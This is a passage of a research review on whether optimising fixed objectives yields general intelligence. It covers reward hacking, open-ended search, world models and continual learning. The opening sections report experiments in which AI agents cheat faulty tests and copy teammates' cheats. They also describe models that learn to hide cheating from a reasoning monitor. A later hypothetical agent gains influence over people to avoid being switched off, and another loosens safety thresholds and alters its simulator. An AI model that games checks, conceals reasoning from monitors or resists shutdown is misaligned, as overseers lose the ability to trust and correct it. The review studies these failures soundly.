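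Hacking can also appear after training has ended. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Correct code had to fail that test. The instructions forbade tricks to get past it and told the agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, though one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for most of the agents and for all the results in this table:

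| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the shared record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| On a new problem, after an earlier accepted cheat | 70% |
| On a new problem, after an earlier empty record | 32% |
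| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network of 256 agents, without one | 2% |

One sentence could be enough to start the cheating. When 68 agents working alone read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of them cheated. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

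The experiments show that a trained model's honesty can depend heavily on what its surroundings seem to permit. They do not measure what happens as optimisation increases, because the agents' weights never changed. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. Not every model cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

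Punishing cheating during training can teach models to hide it. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read models' written reasoning, then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

### No competence, or competence with the wrong aim

Optimising a fixed objective fails to produce general competence when a loophole is easy to exploit and leaves little more to gain. The boat in the lagoon, for example, learned precise timing and nothing about racing. But a strong enough optimiser won't fail this way on every fixed objective. Winning at Go offered AlphaZero no such shortcut, and some shortcuts require a lot of ability. A tutoring system that forged its students' exam results would have to understand schools, records and the people who check them.

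A fixed objective can instead produce general competence but direct it toward the wrong goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, defend this view for objectives that depend only on outcomes. In their example, an agent runs the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing safety simulations. The danger comes from the agent's competence. An agent acting at random would do little harm, since it couldn't get its code accepted. A very capable one might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces the number of outages, and then alter the simulator so that the code still passes.

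Under their main theorem, a safe reward must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and *D* depends on how much better than an arbitrary goal the reward has to be. If *D* is 2 bits and *p* is one in a trillion, the designer has to convey two trillion bits, and each comparison between two answers conveys at most one.

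The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number would still be enormous, but their argument relies on a further assumption about which outcomes an agent can reach. They also prove that an agent with limited capabilities can do better than the starting point even with a poor reward, which fits the peak in Gao's curves.

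In rich environments, competence with the wrong aim seems to me the more plausible result. Silver and colleagues argued for a single reward using the example of an agent that collects pebbles. Suppose it can gather 1,000 pebbles a day by hand, or spend 100 days acquiring a quarry that yields 100,000 a day. Over a year, gathering by hand brings 365,000 pebbles and the quarry brings 26.5 million, so the agent gains from acquiring money, land and machines. It also gains from influence over people, because a 10% risk that its owners will switch it off on the day the quarry opens lowers its expected total by 2.65 million pebbles, seven times what it could gather by hand in the year. Skalse and his co-authors cite a proof by Turner and colleagues that the best policies for most rewards tend to seek power, but add that nobody had rigorously shown that slightly wrong rewards lead to catastrophe.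 The proof also concerns the best policies, and a trained agent may be far from optimal.

Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent agent that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They find it worrying that Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector as good news without discussing safety. Vamplew and colleagues propose separate rewards, including some for safety and ethics, so that the agent learns policies for many possible trade-offs. People would choose among these policies, review the consequences and adjust their choice. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, an agent that had never weighed animal safety against production could recognise its uncertainty and ask for help or shut down.

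Separate rewards would make an agent's trade-offs easier to inspect, but each reward is still a proxy. An agent that trades electricity for a household, with one reward for comfort and another for low costs, might still submit bluff bids if nobody had thought to add a reward for honest dealing. Vamplew and his co-authors accept that a superhuman agent might deceive its overseers, and that their approach guarantees nothing in that case.

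Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, is more optimistic about systems that start from human text. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he argues that a model trained to predict people's writing learns roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust towards honesty and helpfulness. He thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising such models before agents that learn only from reward. Human text also contains far more information about what people care about than any set of comparisons could, which partly meets the need for trillions of bits.

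However, the models that cheated in Vaid's experiments had also learned from human text, and people's writing includes plenty of cheating. The protection may also weaken as developers add more reinforcement learning, which moves a model away from its pretrained starting point. Marklund and his co-authors consider staying close to that point a real safeguard, but one that limits what the system can achieve. It is also unavailable to anyone who wants to use the recipe without additions. Transformer reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on agents that don't imitate human data at all, so their designers would have to give them human values some other way.

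## Search without a fixed goal

An objective can fail even if it has no loophole. A robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze can get stuck in a dead end beside the exit if the only way out starts in the opposite direction. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that ambitious goals are especially likely to mislead a search in this way. They found that a search can sometimes reach its goal sooner when it isn't rewarded for getting closer.

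### Why progress can mislead

One of their examples is a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together. Another is a two-legged robot learning to walk. If its score is the distance it covers, the best early attempts are the ones that fall furthest forward, and getting better at falling probably won't lead to walking. The general argument goes like this:

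1. A search makes small changes to the candidates it has kept.
2. An ambitious goal is many changes away, so the search has to pass through intermediate candidates, or *stepping stones*.
3. Many stepping stones don't resemble the goal, so they score badly on a measure of closeness to it.
4. A search that keeps only the best scorers discards them and ends up in a dead end.
5. Designers could reward the right stepping stones instead, but for an ambitious goal nobody knows in advance what they are.

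The third step holds for only some problems. In Go, a slightly stronger player is usually a good starting point for a much stronger one, so AlphaZero could improve just by trying to win. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, which Lehman and Stanley also published in 2011, makes the stronger claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less usefully it guides a search.

### Novelty search in a maze

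Their alternative, *novelty search*, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. In the maze experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The search worked as follows:

1. Each network in the population steers the robot for a fixed time, and the program records where the robot ends up. This final position counts as the network's behaviour.
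2. The program compares that position with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier ones, and gives a higher score to positions far from the others.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the position goes into the archive.
4. The highest-scoring networks reproduce with random changes, which can add neurons and connections, and the cycle repeats.
5. The search stops if a robot happens to end up at the goal. The goal plays no other part.

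The novelty of a behaviour *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>*k*</sub>:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

In the maze, distance is measured as the square of the ordinary distance between two robots' final positions. Suppose *k* is 3. Robot A ends in a dead end 20 units from the goal, where its nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away, so its novelty is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 4.7. Robot B ends in an empty corridor 80 units from the goal, with neighbours 10, 12 and 15 units away, so its novelty is (100 + 144 + 225)/3 = 156.3. B therefore scores higher in novelty search, although A would score higher in a search that rewards closeness to the goal. Once three other robots have stopped less than a unit from B's position, the novelty of that spot drops below 1 and the search favours robots that end elsewhere.

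Lehman and Stanley compared this with the same evolutionary method rewarding closeness to the goal, and with random selection of parents. These are the numbers of successful runs:

| Reward | Medium maze (40 runs) | Hard maze (40 runs) | Hard maze without two outer walls (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| None (random selection) | 21 | 4 | – |

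In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. Both methods usually failed even after 250,000 trials, while novelty search needed about 35,000 trials per success. In the medium maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both always succeeded, but novelty search was three times as fast.

The last column shows how much novelty search relied on the walls. With two of them gone, a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes. The choice of behaviour to record mattered too. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only how far from the goal each robot ended, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because it treated places far apart as the same if they were equally far from the goal. But recording 200 positions along the route instead of one made no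 significant difference.

Straight-line distance was a bad objective for this maze. A score based on the distance left to walk along the corridors would have led the robot directly to the exit. But calculating that score requires a map of the maze, and nobody has an equivalent map for general intelligence.

### Pictures that nobody planned

Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, let people breed pictures. Users saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked as parents of the next 15. They could publish a result for anyone else to continue from. A small network generated each picture by computing the colour of every point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Users followed their own tastes, with no common goal, and bred recognisable pictures of butterflies, cars, apples and skulls.

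Woolley and Stanley turned six of these images into targets in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011). They used Picbreeder's evolutionary software but replaced the users with a score for similarity to the target. Each run could last up to 30,000 generations of 150 images.

| Target | Generations in Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
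| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Picbreeder's users reached the skull after seeing roughly 1,100 images along its line of descent, whereas each failed automated search for it tried 4.5 million. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a program that selected images for their resemblance to a skull would not have favoured them.

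The comparison favours Picbreeder because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets from images it had already produced. They accept that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. Picbreeder only had to produce something interesting, whereas the automatic search had to reproduce a particular image. The result's relevance to general intelligence therefore depends on whether general intelligence is a narrow target, like that one skull, or a broad one, like any recognisable picture. Picbreeder also relied on many people to recognise promising images, such as the doughnut, which is a large contribution from outside the search.

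The failures also depended on the search method. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can copy the skull almost perfectly with the image as its fixed target, if someone first rearranges the evolved network into regular layers. So a fixed target doesn't always prevent success, even when the stepping stones to that target look nothing like it.

### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined what such a copy had learned. They trained a network of the same layered design, starting from random weights, to draw Picbreeder's skull. Each neuron's output also varies from point to point, so they could display it as a picture and compare the two networks neuron by neuron.

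In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the neurons showed a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while changing one in the copy distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

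Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation *fractured*, because the copy handles one idea in several disconnected places, and *entangled*, because ideas that should be separate interfere with each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. In their example, GPT-3 added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. A network like this might perform well on familiar tasks but still be poor at extending what it has learned.

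This is a real difference between the networks, but weak evidence about large models. The copy had to match one picture, and nothing rewarded it for a tidy method. A language model has to handle millions of different texts, so reusing one method of addition would help it more. Kumar and colleagues reply that better performance can hide fractures without repairing them. That may be right, but it makes their hypothesis hard to test from a model's answers alone. They don't claim that gradient descent always causes fractures, and say a new way of using it might avoid them.

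A team that includes Lehman and Stanley has since found a candidate. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network alongside the main one. The second network tries to compress the main network's internal activity and then reconstruct it, and the main network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}.$$

The weight λ sets how much the reconstruction errors count. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the main network can reduce its total loss by making its internal patterns more regular. When it learned to draw Picbreeder's butterfly this way, those patterns followed the butterfly's shape much more closely than the patterns in a conventionally trained network.

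Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on division modulo 97, where 1 ÷ 2 = 49 because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. A small network built like a language model usually memorises its practice problems long before it can solve new ones. In one ordinary run, it learned the practice problems within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the rest. With the second network, the typical run needed about one-twelfth as many steps. Each step takes more computation, so total computation fell by a smaller factor.

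These are toy problems, and the designers tuned the settings by trial and error. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that only open-ended search can produce well-organised networks. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that gradient descent may also produce them with a suitable extra term in the loss.

### Keeping many solutions and inventing tasks

Later methods combine the search for variety with a measure of success. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps a grid of solutions. For a six-legged robot, the designer might sort possible gaits into cells by how much they use each leg. The program repeatedly alters a stored gait and tests the result, which it keeps if the matching cell is empty or holds a slower gait. A slow but unusual gait can survive in its own cell and later lead to a faster one. If a leg breaks, the robot can search the grid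 for a gait that hardly uses that leg.

Go-Explore applies a similar idea to video games that rarely give points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a rolling skull to fetch a key before scoring anything, and random play almost never gets that far. Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells and records how it reached each one. It then returns to a stored cell, explores from there and saves any new cells it finds.

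Suppose a route has ten stages, and random play gets through each one 1% of the time. A player who always restarts from the beginning completes the route about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. A player who can restart from the last completed stage needs about 100 attempts per stage, or 1,000 in all. In 2019 Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues reported an average score of over 43,000 in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, nearly four times the previous record. Their program could return to a place by restoring a saved copy of the game, which is impossible in the physical world.

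POET, which Lehman, Stanley and two colleagues published in 2019, also varies the tasks. It trains simulated two-legged walkers, each paired with its own obstacle course. From time to time it creates new courses by slightly altering existing ones, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also moves a walker to another course if it does better there than that course's current walker. One walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on one knee. Its descendant had to stand up to get over small stumps on another course, and walked better when it returned to flat ground. Hughes and colleagues report that POET's walkers eventually handled courses that direct training could not solve.

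DeepMind's XLand did something similar with three-dimensional game worlds. Its successor offered 25 billion possible tasks, and an agent called AdA trained on the ones it could learn most from. AdA learned to solve a growing range of tasks it had not trained on, some immediately and others after a few attempts.

None of these methods removes everything fixed:

| Method | What stays fixed | What changes |
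|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | How to measure the difference between behaviours | The archive, and with it the score of each behaviour |
| MAP-Elites | The quality score and the grid | The best solution in each cell |
| Go-Explore | The game's score and the rule for grouping screens | The places it can return to |
| POET | The reward for walking and the types of obstacle | The courses, and which walker trains on each |
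| XLand and AdA | The possible worlds and goals, and the reward for reaching a goal | The tasks the agent practises |

People had to choose everything in the middle column. The advantage over plain optimisation comes from keeping candidates that don't yet look useful, or from giving the agent tasks it is ready to learn from.

### Open-ended for whom, and for how long

POET meets, for a while, both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions for open-endedness, novelty and learnability. Its random changes produce courses an observer would not have expected, but each change is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to what it looks like. A language model trained once on a fixed collection of text does not meet the novelty condition, because an observer who had fully learned the patterns in that text would eventually find nothing new in the model's output.

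Under this definition, whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A system that keeps designing new aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from the designs, or for an alien that already knew them all. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles might find them open-ended only until they could remember no more. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended over a limited time. AdA's new abilities started to level off after about a month of training because the variety of its worlds and the size of its network were limited. POET would also stop producing anything new once its walkers could handle every possible terrain.

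Hughes and colleagues conclude that improvement from scaling on fixed data alone will soon level off, and that superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness. Their argument is stronger for the training data than for the finished system. They grant that a model can combine ideas in new ways if something outside it checks the results, and developers have since added proof checkers and program tests that do this. Their definition of open-endedness doesn't require what a system produces to be useful, and they warn that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

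### Is novelty itself a fixed objective?

Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty". Somebody chooses the formula for novelty before the search starts, and it never changes. But a behaviour's score does change, as it did in robot B's corridor, so whether the objective is fixed depends on whether "objective" means the rule or the scores. A reward that depends on the whole history can express such a rule, just as Alice could express her goal for the lamps once the robot's state included what it had done in the hall.

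I would therefore count novelty search as optimisation. It gives us good reason not to assume that rewarding closeness to a goal is the best way to reach it, though it is a poor argument against fixed objectives in general. Its users still have to choose which differences count, and its results can depend heavily on the environment, as the maze with missing walls showed.

A supporter of the recipe can also argue that a rich environment supplies the stepping stones anyway. In board games, self-play does this by providing a steadily stronger opponent. In StarCraft, however, AlphaStar's designers had to keep earlier versions of its players and train others to look for weaknesses, which is close to what Lehman and Stanley recommend. Language models have reached advanced mathematics without novelty search, but their training text contains stepping stones that people found over centuries, often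 while looking for something else. Their success shows that a system can benefit from earlier exploration, but it is weaker evidence about whether the system could have succeeded without that exploration.

### What evolution maximises

Both sides use evolution as their best example. Silver and colleagues describe it as maximising a reward, reproductive success, but Woolley and Stanley point out that flight, photosynthesis and the human brain were never goals of the search that produced them.

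Lehman and Stanley draw on a controversial view in biology that natural selection is not the main cause of growing complexity. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life began near the minimum complexity a cell needs to reproduce, so random change had more room to increase complexity than to reduce it. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at that minimum, and each takes 100 random steps up or down without going below it. The average lineage ends about 8 steps above the minimum, but the most complex one is typically more than 30 steps above it, although nothing favoured complexity. Strong selection could prevent such a rise by eliminating every lineage that temporarily did worse.

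Drift of this kind can explain why some organisms are complex, but explaining why an eye is so well suited to seeing requires selection. But reproductive success isn't a score that keeps rising as organisms improve. In a stable population, one surviving offspring replaces each parent on average, whether the species is a moss or an ape. An animal's success also depends on its rivals, predators and prey, which are evolving too.

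Evolution has a fixed rule, that whatever reproduces persists, but the problems an organism must solve keep changing. This is compatible in principle with Silver and colleagues' claim, because they count other organisms as part of the environment. It gives less support to trying to build intelligence by optimising a single measure of it, because evolution never had such a measure.

### Can a language model replace the explorers?

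If exploration depends on recognising what is interesting, a model trained on human culture might be able to do it. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with a model that can interpret images, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model chose a published image or started afresh, bred it for 20 generations and published the result. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions. In this table, higher scores are better:

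| Who chose the images | Coverage of everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| The model, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With standard settings, the model depicted recognisable objects almost as well as people did, but its collection was hardly more varied than the random one and included dozens of near-identical foxes and fishbones. When given its previous ten steps, it filled much of its collection with the tops of drink cans. People also made bigger jumps between subjects. One lineage of images made by people went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the model reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

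Giving the model many personalities, each with its own tastes, helped considerably. Earle and colleagues' project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), also shows a skull that the model bred. Changing one of its weights usually left it looking like a skull, unlike Kumar and colleagues' trained copy, though the changes were less meaningful than in the human-bred original. This suggests that the route to a solution affects its internal organisation even when humans don't do the choosing. The newer of two Gemini models did worse than the older one, so a more capable model does not necessarily explore better. The experiment tested only models available by early 2026, in one small picture-breeding domain.

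ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, stated on its website in late 2025 that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". The claim about discovery is now harder to defend, because Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, credits Claude with a crucial suggestion. But Alpöge had chosen the problem, which was already famous, so the proof provides little evidence about whether a system can find worthwhile goals for itself.

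A future test, ARC-AGI-4, may address this. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) describe its subject as open-ended innovation, but add that it had no official release material when they wrote, so its tasks and scoring are unknown. Scoring will be difficult because a test of innovation has to recognise good results that nobody listed beforehand. In Earle and colleagues' experiment, one collection had more varied captions than any other, including the human one, but it was full of grey patterns that no person could interpret.

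## World models and continual learning as proposed additions

Open-ended search changes how a system explores, but other critics of scaling think the missing part belongs inside the agent. Yann LeCun wants the agent to have a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and Rich Sutton wants it to keep learning continually. Several cognitive scientists want to build in some of the knowledge that infants seem to be born with. Hardly anyone doubts that these would be useful. The disagreement is over whether a designer has to add them or a large enough learner will develop them because they help it with its objective.

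### Predicting states instead of pixels

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, defines a *world model* as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. An agent with such a model can compare plans before acting on any of them. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his complaint that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. Others use "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term also covers video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit model.

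LeCun's argument against simply scaling today's methods starts from a difference between text and video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, because there are perhaps 100,000 of them. A small greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10<sup>157,826</sup> possible versions. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that nobody knows how to represent a useful distribution over all possible video frames. Most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable, so he proposes leaving it out, as physicists do when they predict a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

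His design, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), learns what to leave out. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied it to more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained two networks together to minimise

$$\bigl\lVert P(E(x),m)-\bar E(y)\bigr\rVert_1.$$

Here *x* is the video with gaps, *m* marks where the gaps are, and *y* is the complete video. The encoder *E* turns a video into a list of numbers, and the predictor *P* predicts the numbers for the missing parts. If the encoder produced zeros for every video, the predictor could avoid all errors by always predicting zero. To prevent this, the targets come from *Ē*, a slowly updated copy of the encoder that training does not directly adjust to make prediction easier.

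The team then froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with records of the arm's movements. This predictor estimates how the scene's representation will change after a given movement. The robot receives a picture of the goal. The program samples 800 possible movements, finds those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and samples again around them. After ten rounds, the robot makes the best movement, observes the scene again and repeats the process.

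The table shows success rates in one of two laboratories, neither of which appeared in the robot data. The Octo model imitates demonstrations, and Cosmos predicts actual video.

| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 0% | 50% |

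Each figure comes from ten trials. Cosmos considered just 80 movements per round and still took four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of better predictions from the effect of faster ones, although speed is one of the advantages LeCun expects from ignoring detail. The researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked, and for the pick-and-place tasks they supplied pictures of the intermediate steps. Prediction errors also build up over longer plans.

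V-JEPA 2 is closer to the standard scaling approach than LeCun's attacks on language models might suggest. Its training minimises a fixed prediction error, and more video, a larger network, longer training and higher resolution together raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by four points. LeCun mainly changes what the model predicts, and he adds a planner written by people. His objection is therefore mostly that the industry has chosen the wrong objective to scale, not that optimising a fixed objective can't work.

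LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), it had about a dozen staff and no product in early June. AMI Labs promises persistent memory, planning and safety guardrails. LeCun told an audience at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

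### Which of LeCun's predictions have failed

LeCun often compares language models with children. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes, roughly the amount of data used to train the largest language models. A child learns from this that unsupported objects fall, while the models struggle with basic physical tasks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes LeCun still making this comparison in July 2026. But a byte of video isn't equivalent to a byte of text, because successive frames are nearly identical. People born blind also often reason normally without any visual input.

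His opponent in the debate, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule produced great complexity. Brown pointed to Olympiad problems that models had solved even though the problems were not in their training data, and he saw no sign that the gains from scaling were running out.

Some of LeCun's more specific predictions have fared badly. In a 2022 podcast, he argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were soon answering questions about such situations correctly.

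He has also argued that long answers must go wrong. If each token has a probability *e* of being a fatal mistake, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is 0.1%, a 10,000-token answer has less than a 0.005% chance of being right. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that a mistake can't be repaired. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches, and models now write correct proofs much longer than 10,000 tokens. The failure of these arguments doesn't settle whether a text model can control a robot well, which is where LeCun's case is strongest.

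### What a capable agent must already contain

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a world model has to be a separate part. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve enough multi-step goals must have a predictive model of its environment encoded in its policy, however it was trained. The theorem has these conditions:

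- The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities don't change.
- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a sticking door opens with probability 70% when the agent pushes it, and a researcher wants to learn this number from the agent. If the agent raises its left hand, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times in the next 100 pushes. If it raises its right hand, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. A perfect agent raises its right hand when *k* is 50 and its left when *k* is 90. It switches at 70, so the researcher can infer the probability from its choices. Repeating this for every action in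 every state recovers the whole model.

An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. If the true probability is *p*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a probability of 50%, this gives:

| Longest goal (*n* steps) | Permitted shortfall (δ) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10% | 7.5 points |
| 1,001 | 10% | 2.4 points |
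| 1,001 | 90% | 7.1 points |

Even an agent that usually fails must know a lot about its surroundings if it still sometimes achieves very long goals. Rare events are an exception. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, the limit in the first row becomes about 0.5 percentage points, five times the probability itself, so the agent might not know that it ever happens. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model.

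Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the conditions. The result still holds if the agent sees only part of the state. It also holds if the agent makes random choices, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

This supports Silver and colleagues' expectation that a single reward would produce whatever knowledge an agent needs. But the theorem assumes a competent agent and doesn't show how to get one, or how much experience that takes. Richens and colleagues see it as a reason to build explicit world models, since learning a world model is unavoidable. They also point out that the agent need not use the encoded knowledge to plan.

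### Othello moves and taxi routes

Experiments on prediction give more direct evidence of what emerges unaided. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The model was not given the board or the rules. The moves in the main dataset were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the lists contained no strategy either. The model still learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

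The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small classifier, which recovered the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model's predicted moves changed to match, so the model was using this representation of the board to predict moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler version of the same code, which records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also treats Othello as evidence that language models learn a system's rules instead of memorising patterns.

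A second experiment gave a less favourable result. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models gave valid routes almost every time. But a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same junction, and these models often didn't. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions looked little like New York. Detours exposed the problem, and one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds when only about 1% of turns were forced off course.

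KataGo had a blind spot for rings of stones because ordinary play rarely produced them. Similarly, training data made up of shortest routes contains few examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn. Models trained on random routes handled wrong turns better.

Part of the failure also came from the network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from 48 layers instead of 12, but little gain from making the layers wider. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) instead changes the objective so that the model predicts several tokens at once. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a world model, but good performance on ordinary cases isn't enough to show that it has. Researchers also need to test the model where its training data offers no shortcut, as with the detours.

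### Networks that stop learning

Even an accurate world model goes out of date. MENACE, the matchbox machine, adjusted its beads after every game, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Updating them continually is hard for two reasons. The better-known one is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. The other is *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn.

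Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2024). They trained a network on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, but accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear network achieves. A simulated four-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning had similar trouble when the friction of the floor kept changing.

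Part of the explanation is that some units become permanently inactive. A typical unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its weights drift until the input is negative for every picture, it always outputs zero, and gradient descent no longer changes it. Other units become redundant, and some weights grow so large that further learning hardly alters them.

The team's remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps replacing the least useful units. It tracks each unit's usefulness *u* with a running average:

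$$u\leftarrow \eta u+(1-\eta)\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|.$$

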